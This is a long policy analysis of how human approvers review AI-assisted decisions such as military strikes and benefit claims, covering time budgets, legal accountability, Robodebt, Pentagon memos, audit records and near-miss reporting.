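| Review trigger | The unit records the model, confidence, evidence and flags, and reviews the strike afterwards | None |

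Without the second authority, the procedures take 55 seconds and leave the commander 35 to think. With it, five seconds remain.

The spoken confirmation fits easily in the time available. It makes the commander notice where the data came from, although hearing "0.94" aloud doesn't show whether the score is reliable. The flags also fit, provided staff attach them before the recommendation arrives. However, a flag would not stop the strike. It would only add to the paperwork and could trigger a later review. It would be safer if some flags blocked approval until someone resolved the doubt.

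The legal officer's five-question script fits into 30 seconds only if the officer already knows most of the answers, because each question and its answer get six seconds. One question is whether the evidence shows a lawful target without the AI, and another is whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. Nobody can work these out in six seconds, but a lawyer who had followed the case during the previous 16 hours could confirm them. The last question is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. If the answer matters, the commander should take the ten seconds or refuse approval.

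This scenario would require a second authority because a partner made the recommendation. An officer who sees the file for the first time can add little in half a minute, so the second officer would also need to have followed the target beforehand. The review trigger uses none of the 90 seconds and can't help with this strike, but it may expose a fault before the next one.

Most of the useful work would therefore have to happen before 2.47 am. The unit should also agree in advance what happens if time runs out. For a strike on a building, the default should be to hold fire. The article reminds commanders that they can say no, and saying no is easier if it needs no special explanation.

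### When speed saves lives

Commanders have good reasons to want fast decisions. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Destroying a missile launcher before it fires protects soldiers and any civilians near the missile's target. If a missile will land in two minutes, an approver who takes 20 minutes to decide will be too late to stop it.

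Speed can also prevent mistaken attacks. Military Times reports that Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the congressional commission that AI can help verify intelligence, spot changes in images and decide which incoming drones and missiles to deal with first. Software that compared old and new images of Minab might have flagged changes there years before the war. Faster communication gives a commander more time to call off an attack when a crew sees children nearby.

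These arguments justify a short review only where delay is dangerous. The school had been visible for years and posed no immediate threat. A force may want to hit many fixed sites on the first day to keep the advantage of surprise, but it can review them in advance. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are buildings. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 300 hours, which two people could do in a month by working five hours a day each. Checking each building for recent changes just before the attack, at two minutes each, would take another 30 hours, or about a day for four people. This works only if political leaders give enough notice. Before the attack on Iran, the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets.

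### Ways to make more room for judgement

When a target can wait, the simplest remedy is for the commander to limit strikes to the number that approvers can review. Ten approvers who spend 20 minutes on each file can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. However, the delay gives the enemy more time to hide or retaliate.

The law of war also gives commanders a reason to slow down. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. Wolf thinks this rule probably also binds states that have not joined the treaty. A commander who chooses the pace of a campaign partly determines what is feasible, so a heavy workload is a poor excuse for skipping a check when the attack could safely have waited.

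Hiring more approvers lets a force keep its pace. A large army should be able to find 42 suitable people, though training them takes time. But they will share blind spots if they all read the same summaries. Each would also see only about 24 of the day's 1,000 proposals, too few to notice a fault that recurs across the list, so someone would have to compare the approvers' rejections.

Verifying targets earlier can prevent more mistakes for the same effort. Wolf argues that a force can reduce mistakes at every stage before a name or building reaches the operator. It can examine which groups it counts as lawful targets, whether to use software to identify their members, and which features the software looks for. Removing a misleading feature, such as frequent calls to a relative, improves every later list of proposed targets.

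Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong and approvers catch half of the errors, so 50 wrong strikes go ahead. If an earlier rule holds back every target without a recent image, including 80 of the wrong ones, approvers who still catch half of the remaining errors will let ten through. They may miss somewhat more than half, because the remaining errors could be harder to spot.

The final approver needs to know which early checks someone has actually done, so each file should list them with the date and the name of the person who did each one. War on the Rocks suggests also using AI to challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help busy approvers, but the magazine concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

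When there is too little time for any useful review, a standing authorisation is more honest than having an operator approve each action in a few seconds. For example, a commander could spend a day setting the limits within which an air-defence battery may fire automatically, such as the area and the speed and course of the objects it may hit. This is reasonable because an incoming missile can largely be identified by its speed and course. No similar measurements show whether a house is a military target, so strikes on houses still need individual approval.

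An agency can find a sensible minimum time for such decisions by giving approvers files with planted errors and varying the time limit. Suppose they catch 20% of the errors in 20 seconds, 55% in two minutes, 80% in ten minutes and 82% in 20 minutes. Ten minutes would be a good minimum, since doubling it would double the staff needed and catch only another 2% of the errors. If approvers instead caught only 20% in 20 minutes, the agency should improve the information in the file before giving them more time.

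## Who answers when an approved action goes wrong?

Even an approver with a good file and 20 minutes to read it will sometimes approve a mistaken strike, arrest or refusal of benefits. The consequences for that person depend mostly on what they knew. Courts rarely convict anyone of a war crime for an honest mistake, but an employer can punish carelessness, and a state can owe compensation even if none of its officials committed a crime.

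| Form of responsibility | Who answers | Knowledge or fault required | If the approver reasonably trusted a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | The person who approved the action | Usually intent and knowledge; some courts accept recklessness | Probably no conviction |
| Command | The superior of someone who committed a crime | Knew or had reason to know, and failed to prevent or punish the crime | Probably none, because there may be no crime by a subordinate |
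| State | The state whose forces or officials acted | A breach of the state's obligations; no official need be guilty | Depends on whether the state did everything feasible to check |
| Disciplinary | An officer or employee | A breach of the service's rules, often through carelessness | Little or no penalty, if the trust really was reasonable |

### An honest mistake

In the invented air strike, the target engagement authority approved an attack on a family's house, believing that enemy officers were using it. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused had neither. The commander meant to hit a command post and didn't know about the second-hand phones, so a prosecution would probably fail. Some courts have applied a lower standard. In the case of the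 Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence was not.

A warning could change the outcome. If staff had reported three earlier strikes on people who had bought second-hand phones, and the commander approved the next such file without asking who held the phones, the approval would start to look reckless. But under a test based on knowledge, an approver who never asks how often the software is wrong may be safer in court than one who asks and approves anyway. Judges can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

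West (2024), a Canadian law professor and former army officer, argues in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that fears of an "accountability gap" are overblown. West says the law already forbids commanders to rely on AI that is worse at distinguishing civilians from combatants than their own staff would be in the same situation. To judge that, a commander needs to know how well the system makes the distinction, how often staff update its data, and how it weighs new information against old. Knowing the last two might have saved the family. West argues that a commander who relies on a system without reasonably understanding it is liable if a war crime follows.

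This is a good standard of conduct, but it leaves open whether a war crime has occurred, which usually depends on someone's state of mind. West accepts that nobody is criminally liable for an unforeseeable hardware or software failure, and adds that AI makes such software failures more likely. Ordinary shells also go astray without anyone being guilty, so unforeseeable AI failures create no new gap in liability. The second-hand phones are different because anyone could have foreseen that phones change hands, and this commander didn't think of it. That is negligence, which the law of war crimes mostly doesn't punish.

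### Superiors and states

Command responsibility requires less knowledge. Superiors are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But a subordinate must have committed a crime. If the analyst who listed the house honestly believed the ranking, the analyst probably committed no crime, and no court can convict the software. The HALO Act's "designated commander" would make it clear whom Congress should question, but the Act doesn't lower the level of fault required for a criminal conviction.

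West relies on state responsibility to cover cases where no individual is guilty. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in a war, even when they exceed their orders. If they breach international law, the state must end the breach, guarantee that it won't happen again, and pay reparations. West reasons that a state that wants the benefits of autonomous weapons must accept the risk that they behave unpredictably.

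But West also says that the lawfulness of an attack depends on the information available to the commander when it began. A government could therefore argue that it owes nothing for a reasonable mistake about a house, because the mistake breached no obligation. That argument would be weak if the government had skipped feasible checks, so the UN mission's finding about inadequate verification at Minab matters. Even a strong claim has to be enforced, and the family of a pupil killed at Minab cannot compel the United States to pay.

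Armed forces mostly deal with honest mistakes through discipline. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building and chose the hospital because it seemed to match the description. The military's investigation found breaches of the rules of engagement and the law of war, but commanders concluded that these were not war crimes because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, such as reprimands and removal from command, and none faced a criminal trial. An official who approved an action because they trusted a wrong AI output could expect similar penalties.

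### The moral crumple zone

Discipline can easily fall on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to a failure in a highly automated system can take the blame for it despite having had little power to prevent it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

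One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system told a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling water. They made a mistake, but the designers had given them a light that showed the command and not the valve's position.

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors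 decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

An officer who gets 20 seconds for each target is in a similar position. Sterz and colleagues would probably not hold that officer morally responsible for a mistake. But the officer's signature makes it easy to blame the officer and harder to blame the supplier and the headquarters that set the pace.

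A named person should still sign. Otherwise, everyone involved in the invented air strike could blame somebody else, and the family's relatives would have no one to question. A person who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to look at the file. Elish's argument is better understood as an objection to naming only the last person in the chain. The analyst could answer for the age of the phone link, the official who authorised the system for its known faults, and the commander for approving an undated file. Senior managers in British finance already answer in roughly this way for failing to take reasonable steps within a defined area. Before disciplining an approver, an agency should have to show that the approver had the time, information and authority to refuse.

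### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented civil case, and blame did reach senior officials, though slowly. The software used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing and correctly said so. The department would then demand repayment of benefits the person had been entitled to.

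Jones's *Fearful and forceless* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019. A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services until 2017, did nothing of substance when information came to light that averaging was illegal, and failed to act on opportunities to get legal advice. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred six people for investigation.

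Discipline came first. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times* reported. Campbell had committed 12 breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, 13. The Commissioner found that Campbell had let averaging resume in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate. Unlike a test of actual knowledge, this standard covers a senior official who avoids finding out. Leon's breaches included telling the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was not uncertain. Leon insisted that she had behaved with integrity.

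Neither faced a penalty, because both had left the public service. The commissioner recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four people who remained, and one retired before the sanction took effect. Front-line and junior staff had no power to stop the scheme, and The Conversation quotes the commissioner as saying that they had properly raised concerns but nobody had listened.

The corruption inquiry took longer. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) decided not to investigate because doing so would duplicate earlier work. According to Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals*, the commission's inspector then found that its head should have withdrawn from that decision because of a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge reversed it. In March 2026 the NACC found that two of the six people, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged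 in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the report as a rejection of the claim about misleading Cabinet.

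Both corruption findings concern deceiving other officials, not approving an unlawful calculation. The NACC also ruled out referring the pair for criminal charges, which a victim of the scheme called "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Part of the difficulty, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, is that anti-corruption commissions can force people to give evidence, but prosecutors cannot then use that evidence against them. This helps to establish what happened but somewhat reduces the chance of punishing anyone. By April 2026 all the investigations that the sealed chapter recommended had finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

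The government paid much more than its officials did. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. State liability worked reasonably well for these victims because they could sue in their own country's courts. But taxpayers bore the cost, so the payments gave the next departmental head little personal reason to seek legal advice.

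### When would a self-interested approver refuse?

Suppose an approver thinks there is a probability p that the software's output is wrong, and cares only about the consequences for themselves. A wrong approval would cost them A and a wrong refusal R. Approving has an expected cost of p × A, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. They will refuse when the first is larger, which means when

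p > R ÷ (A + R)

| Personal consequences (invented) | A | R | Refuses if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superiors punish lost opportunities more than mistakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Both mistakes cost the same | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Wrong approvals end careers | 10 | 1 | about 9% |

The approver in the first row will sign a strike file they think is 70% likely to be wrong. They also have little reason to investigate. If a phone call could raise their estimate of the chance of error from 5% to at most 60%, they would approve whatever they learned.

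High penalties for wrong approvals cause the opposite problem. If the approver in the last row receives 100 files that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, they will refuse all of them, blocking about 90 sound actions to stop about ten bad ones. That may be right for strikes on houses. If a mistaken strike does 20 times as much harm as a wrongly cancelled one, the approver should refuse when the chance of error is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Refusing every file would be disastrous for urgent surgery. The ratio of A to R should therefore roughly match the ratio of the harms, which differs from one kind of decision to another.

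Approvers care about the penalty they expect, which is smaller than the one in the rulebook. A penalty of 10 that follows only one wrong approval in 20 has an expected value of 0.5. Superiors notice a refusal the same day, but a wrong approval may never come to light, or may do so after the approver has retired, as happened with Robodebt. So the penalty for a wrong approval (A) tends to be lower than it looks, while the penalty for refusing (R) comes promptly.

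Real approvers also have consciences, and many would refuse a doubtful strike even if refusing would hurt them. The formula is still useful for checking a rule, because it shows which decision the rule encourages when an approver is tired, ambitious or unsure.

### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 encourages approval by requiring officials to explain any refusal to a joint task force. Many of the systems it covers don't involve AI, but the same incentives apply to those that do. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's announcement, adds that if an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office, so delaying a decision is no longer a safe alternative to refusing.

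A corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, continued to discourage delays and denials. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force responsible for getting the systems into use, rather than through a deputy general counsel as in the earlier version.

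These rules raise R, because a wrong refusal now comes with the official's name on it and a powerful reader. They also put a cost on refusals that turn out to be right, since the official has to write the explanation in either case. If c is that cost, the threshold becomes

p > (R + c) ÷ (A + R)

Suppose A was 4 and R was 1 before the memo, so that an official refused any system with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. If the memo raises R to 2 and adds a c of 1, the threshold rises to 50%. Requiring an equally demanding explanation for approvals would cancel c and lower the threshold to 33%.

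Whether this is too high depends on where the threshold stood before, and the Pentagon has some evidence that it was too low. DefenseScoop reported that an inspector general found a large percentage of installations had no operational approval to use counter-drone systems, and that procedures differed drastically between the services. Officials who delayed requests faced no personal consequences. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a task force spokesman said the memo supports lawful, safe and effective operations by treating administrative delay as a risk. The announcement also states that the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

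Signed refusals also help the task force see patterns, such as five officials rejecting the same jammer because it interferes with aircraft radios. The task force will learn much less about doubtful approvals, because nobody has to send it the reasons for those. The Pentagon could fix this by also requiring a signed note of the "risk of action" for each interim approval, and by counting how many of the approved systems later caused an accident. It would be unwise to copy the present rule for individual strikes, because a wrong approval can kill a family, while a refused target will often still be there the next day.

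### A penalty for oversight that doesn't work

Raising A for the individual approver is one way to correct the balance. Another is to make the company that promises human review pay when the review fails. Bauer's formal model of September 2026 covers such payments under penalty clauses in contracts between clients and firms that sell AI-assisted expert work, such as audits or readings of medical scans. It does not cover punishing officials.

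A client cannot see whether a firm's human reviewers would catch an AI error. The firm can make its promise of careful review believable by agreeing to pay a large sum if they miss one, since a firm with careless reviewers could not afford to make the same offer. The sum has to exceed the client's loss because the client cannot always prove the failure. If a client can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. The chance of proof is lower when the reviewer's tools run on the same model as the AI under review, because both will tend to make the same mistake.

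Courts limit such promises. American courts compare the agreed sum with the actual or anticipated loss. English courts, since a Supreme Court decision in 2015, ask whether it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer supposes that a court might recognise the upkeep of human oversight as such an interest, but only if penalty clauses really do sustain oversight in that market. Whether they do depends on how large a penalty the parties expect courts to enforce, so the legal ceiling depends partly on what people expect it to be. For England the model gives

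next expected multiple = 1 + 3 × share of cases in which the current expected multiple is large enough

The multiple is the enforceable penalty divided by the client's loss. If the parties expect a multiple of 2, it is large enough in about 46% of Bauer's cases, so the next expected multiple is about 2.4, and it keeps rising until it reaches 4. If they expect 1.5, it is large enough in only about 1% of cases, and the expected multiple falls to 1, which is plain compensation. The dividing line between these two outcomes is 1.77. A firm can't credibly promise to pay more than its capital and insurance would cover, and some insurers began withdrawing cover for generative AI in January 2026. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, the expected multiple can fall below 1.77 and stay there after the cover returns.

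The logic holds, and Bauer had the central steps checked in the proof language Lean, but courts may not behave this way. Bauer knows of no judgment that recognises human oversight as a protected interest, and says that one ruling against it would make the English case the same as the American one. The figure of 3 comes from litigation in which English judges upheld a default interest rate at four times the normal rate, which is very different from reviewing medical scans. With other plausible inputs, the dividing line ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2.

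The least convincing assumption is that judges would recognise the interest only where penalties are already large enough to work. A hospital has an obvious interest in competent reviewers even if no contract has yet managed to secure them, and a judge could recognise that. The ceiling would then no longer depend on expectations, and the trap would disappear. The trap also depends on firms always writing in the largest penalty the law might allow. Bauer shows that there would be no dividing line if courts enforced only the multiple that people currently expect. Firms could also avoid the doctrine by drafting the payment as a price adjustment.

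For public agencies, the useful part of the model is its simplest point, that a penalty's effect is proportional to the chance of proving the failure. The same is true of A. If investigators can establish only one wrong approval in five, an agency can restore the deterrent by multiplying the penalty by five, which would be unfair to the few who are caught, or by keeping records good enough to establish most wrong approvals. The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Robodebt's investigators were still examining decisions from 2015 in 2026, so an agency that deletes its logs after the minimum period will often have destroyed the evidence before anyone asks for it.

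## Who checks the approvers?

Review starts with the record of the decision, because an agency can't discipline an approver fairly without finding out what the approver knew at the time. A reviewer picks a case, either at random or because someone complained or something went wrong, and reconstructs what happened. If there was a fault, the agency should look for other cases with the same fault, correct them, compensate the people harmed, and decide whether anyone deserves a sanction. In the invented air strike, a reviewer who noticed that the summary gave no date for the phone link could search for every other target that commanders had approved on an undated link, which would probably save more lives than a reprimand.

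### What a record must hold

| Item in the record | What a reviewer of the invented air strike could learn |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether that version had a known fault, and which other targets it proposed |
| Inputs, with dates and sources | How old the link between the phones and the officers was |
| Output and confidence score | How strongly the software recommended the house |
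| What the approver saw | That the two-page summary left out the date |
| Time spent | Whether the commander could have read the file |
| The approver's name and reasons | Whether the commander asked who lived there |
| Outcome | That a family lived in the house |

Software can save most of this automatically, in a form the approver cannot edit. The approver has to supply the reasons, preferably in a sentence or two written before the action, because an explanation written after a disaster is weaker evidence.

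Joseph Chapa, the former officer who called for more AI education, also told Congress that some AI systems are hard to audit afterwards, Military Times reported. The supplier may have withdrawn the old model, or the same inputs may produce a different answer the second time. The agency should therefore keep the original output and the means to reproduce it. Even if nobody can explain the model's score, the record will show whether the approver had any other grounds.

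The defence bill before the U.S. Senate would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are good enough for a later review. It does not mention the approver's reasons or what was on the screen. Another section would make contractors list the versions of their models and record who changed them, when and why. That would identify the versions in use, but not necessarily the one that proposed a particular house as a target. The record-keeping duty applies only as far as practicable, and the bill's exception for systems that are not weapons could exempt targeting software from it.

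### A strike without a record

Commentators sometimes write that the Pentagon cannot tell whether it used AI in its 2024 strikes in Iraq. The claim comes from *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that Project Maven's image-recognition software had helped find targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

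When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because if nobody recorded the use of AI, an investigator would find no indication of it even if it had been used.

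The spokesperson was talking about one strike. Airwars' opening line extends the admission to "specific airstrikes", and Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, applies it to reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year. Even the narrower admission is damning, because the military had completed what it called a comprehensive investigation of this strike. The answer also matters for future strikes. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts like those of western Iraq, so investigators would want to know whether the software had misidentified something.

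The remedy could take little work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff had to copy that label into the strike file, an investigator could answer the reporters' question in minutes.

### What each reviewer can see, compel and change

| Reviewer | Can see | Can compel | Can change |
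|---|---|---|---|
| Internal legal and civil liberties offices | Secret files, often before the action | Only what the agency's head will support | Advice, training and procedures |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their agency's records | Documents, including by subpoena from outsiders | Nothing directly; they recommend |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Warrants, applications and the agencies' systems | Information from officials, who have a legal duty to provide it | Can refuse warrants; after an inspection, mostly recommends |
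| Courts | What the parties put before them | Documents and testimony, subject to secrecy claims | Can overturn decisions, award damages and convict |
| Legislatures | Official reports, hearings and some secret briefings | Documents and witnesses, usually if the majority agrees | Laws and budgets |
| The press | Witnesses, satellite images and leaks | Nothing | Public opinion |

Internal lawyers are the only reviewers here who routinely see a strike file in time to stop a mistake, but they also depend most on the people they check. The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth's Pentagon fired the military's top lawyers, who advise leaders on the law of war. The lawyers who remain can see the risk of objecting even if no one explicitly threatens them.

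American intelligence agencies have a similar weakness. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a new law that requires the agencies' heads to track how well their AI performs, including its safety and lawfulness. The law is much less detailed than the Biden administration's guidance, which called for evaluation by an independent reviewing authority. Toh worries that criteria as general as "efficacy" will lead to box-ticking. Agency heads also have little reason to look for evidence that a system is failing after they have told Congress it works.

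Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves warrants and also sends inspectors to agencies and police forces to read the files behind earlier ones. If they find a serious error that significantly harmed someone, the Commissioner must tell that person, provided this is in the public interest. The person can then complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court that can cancel warrants and award compensation. The duty to notify is valuable because people under secret surveillance would otherwise not know they had reason to complain.

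Inspectors can still miss a great deal. In 2019 the security service MI5 disclosed that it had been keeping intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. Judges had approved its warrants on the understanding that it followed the rules. The Tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully since late 2014, but declined to cancel the warrants. Inspectors need to test the system itself, because reading the applications alone would not reveal a fault like this or one in the software that supplied them.

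Courts have the strongest remedies but hear few cases about military force. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim by relatives of two Yemeni men who had died in a drone strike, because it considered the choice of target a matter for the executive. Claimants have done better in domestic cases. Ed Bridges won his case over facial recognition in Wales, and Robodebt's victims obtained compensation. These claimants knew what the government had done to them, whereas the al-Rawi family could not have shown that AI was involved.

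Legislators can ask questions that no court would hear, but they often get no answer. On 12 March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target. Senate Democrats also asked about AI, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). As members of the minority, they could not issue subpoenas on their own when the Pentagon withheld its findings. That will change in January 2027, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

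Congress can also limit the information it receives by writing a narrow law. Last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. Airwars describes a targeting team of about 20 people at Fort Bragg. The act would not require an assessment of a tool built only for that team, however many strikes the tool influenced.

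Much of what the public knows about Lavender, Maven and Minab comes from reporters. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told Congress that information on military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments. But reporters have no legal powers, they usually learn about a decision after someone has died, and their sources may know only part of the story.

### The inspector general's review of May 2026

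In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the rest. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed to cut or abolish much of the programme. The Defense Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials had already begun to dismantle the programme.

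The programme's senior steering committee had last met in December 2024. Many of the programme's specialists had left or moved to other work, and one regional or functional command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. The Army stopped funding a data platform, due to start in October 2025, that would have stored civilian-harm reports in a standard form. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to run, needed the platform for three of its nine legal purposes. The centre had 40 civilian staff in late 2024, according to The Intercept, and its remaining staff can no longer follow current operations.

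The programme had problems before the cuts. The steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for each action. It tracked progress with a tool in which offices reported on their own work, and a policy official admitted that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. An agency that lets approvers certify that their own reviews were careful will probably also get incomplete and inaccurate records.

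The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which the law requires it to have and follow. Representative Adam Smith went further, telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations* also treats the finding as showing an actual violation. The Intercept reported that the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

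The response shows the limits of an inspector general's power. The policy chief disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The Joint Staff disputed several findings without supplying new evidence, and proposed nothing that met the recommendation addressed to it. Both recommendations remained unresolved when the review came out, about 15 months after the programme began to unravel. Reporting within three months would have given the inspector general no more power to stop the cuts, but Congress could have acted while more staff were still there.

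The loss of the platform would make it harder to track AI's role in civilian casualties. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved in each incident, which the law does not now require. A shared database would have been the obvious place to collect that information. Without one, officials would have to search each command's files, and might find as little as they did about al-Rawi.

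### Learning from near misses

The reviews described so far usually begin after someone has been harmed. A near-miss report can expose the same fault earlier. Suppose software lists a family's house as a target because it has traced an officer's phone there, and an analyst removes the house after noticing that the officer has sold the phone. This saves the family, but another unit's software may make the same mistake with a different house the next day.

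Section 1647 of the Senate's defence bill would create a central repository for such cases. Staff would have to report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and failures in how people and machines work together. They would also have to report when AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it, so the analyst's discovery would count. The Pentagon would have to look for trends and share the lessons internally. The exception for non-weapon systems does not apply to this part of the section, so targeting software could be exempt from the record-keeping duty but still subject to incident reporting.

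The bill would require the Pentagon to model the repository on aviation where feasible. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

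The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, and its alerts have led to fixes to confusing charts, procedures and equipment. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because training and collision-warning equipment improved over the same period.

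Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had earlier come close to each other near that airport 15,214 times in little more than three years, and that the data had been available to the regulator all along.

The Senate's proposed repository has the same purpose as aviation's reporting systems, but weaker protections. The Secretary of Defense would run it, so staff would report to the organisation that can discipline them. Another clause lets operators raise concerns about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal, but it doesn't provide leniency for an officer who admits nearly approving a bad strike. The House's proposal includes protected disclosures but is vague on other details, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program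 Proposed for DOD* (2026). Negotiators could combine the Senate's definition of an incident with the House's protection, and let a body outside the chain of command receive the reports. Protection should cover honest mistakes but exclude deliberate violations.

### Why an override rate can mislead

Agencies can easily count overrides but, like the refusal rate for warrants, the override rate does not show how many errors the approvers missed. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50 of them:

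| Invented figures | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 36 | 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 14 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 25% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 4 | 150 |

The units have the same override rate, but Unit B approves almost 40 times as many wrong recommendations. A supervisor who checked only the overrides would prefer Unit B, because all 50 of its overrides were correct.

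A reviewer who knows the error rate can tell that Unit B's approvers caught at most a quarter of the errors, because they rejected 50 recommendations when 200 were wrong. For Unit A, the reviewer also has to look at the cases, because its 50 rejections could have included all 40 errors or none of them.

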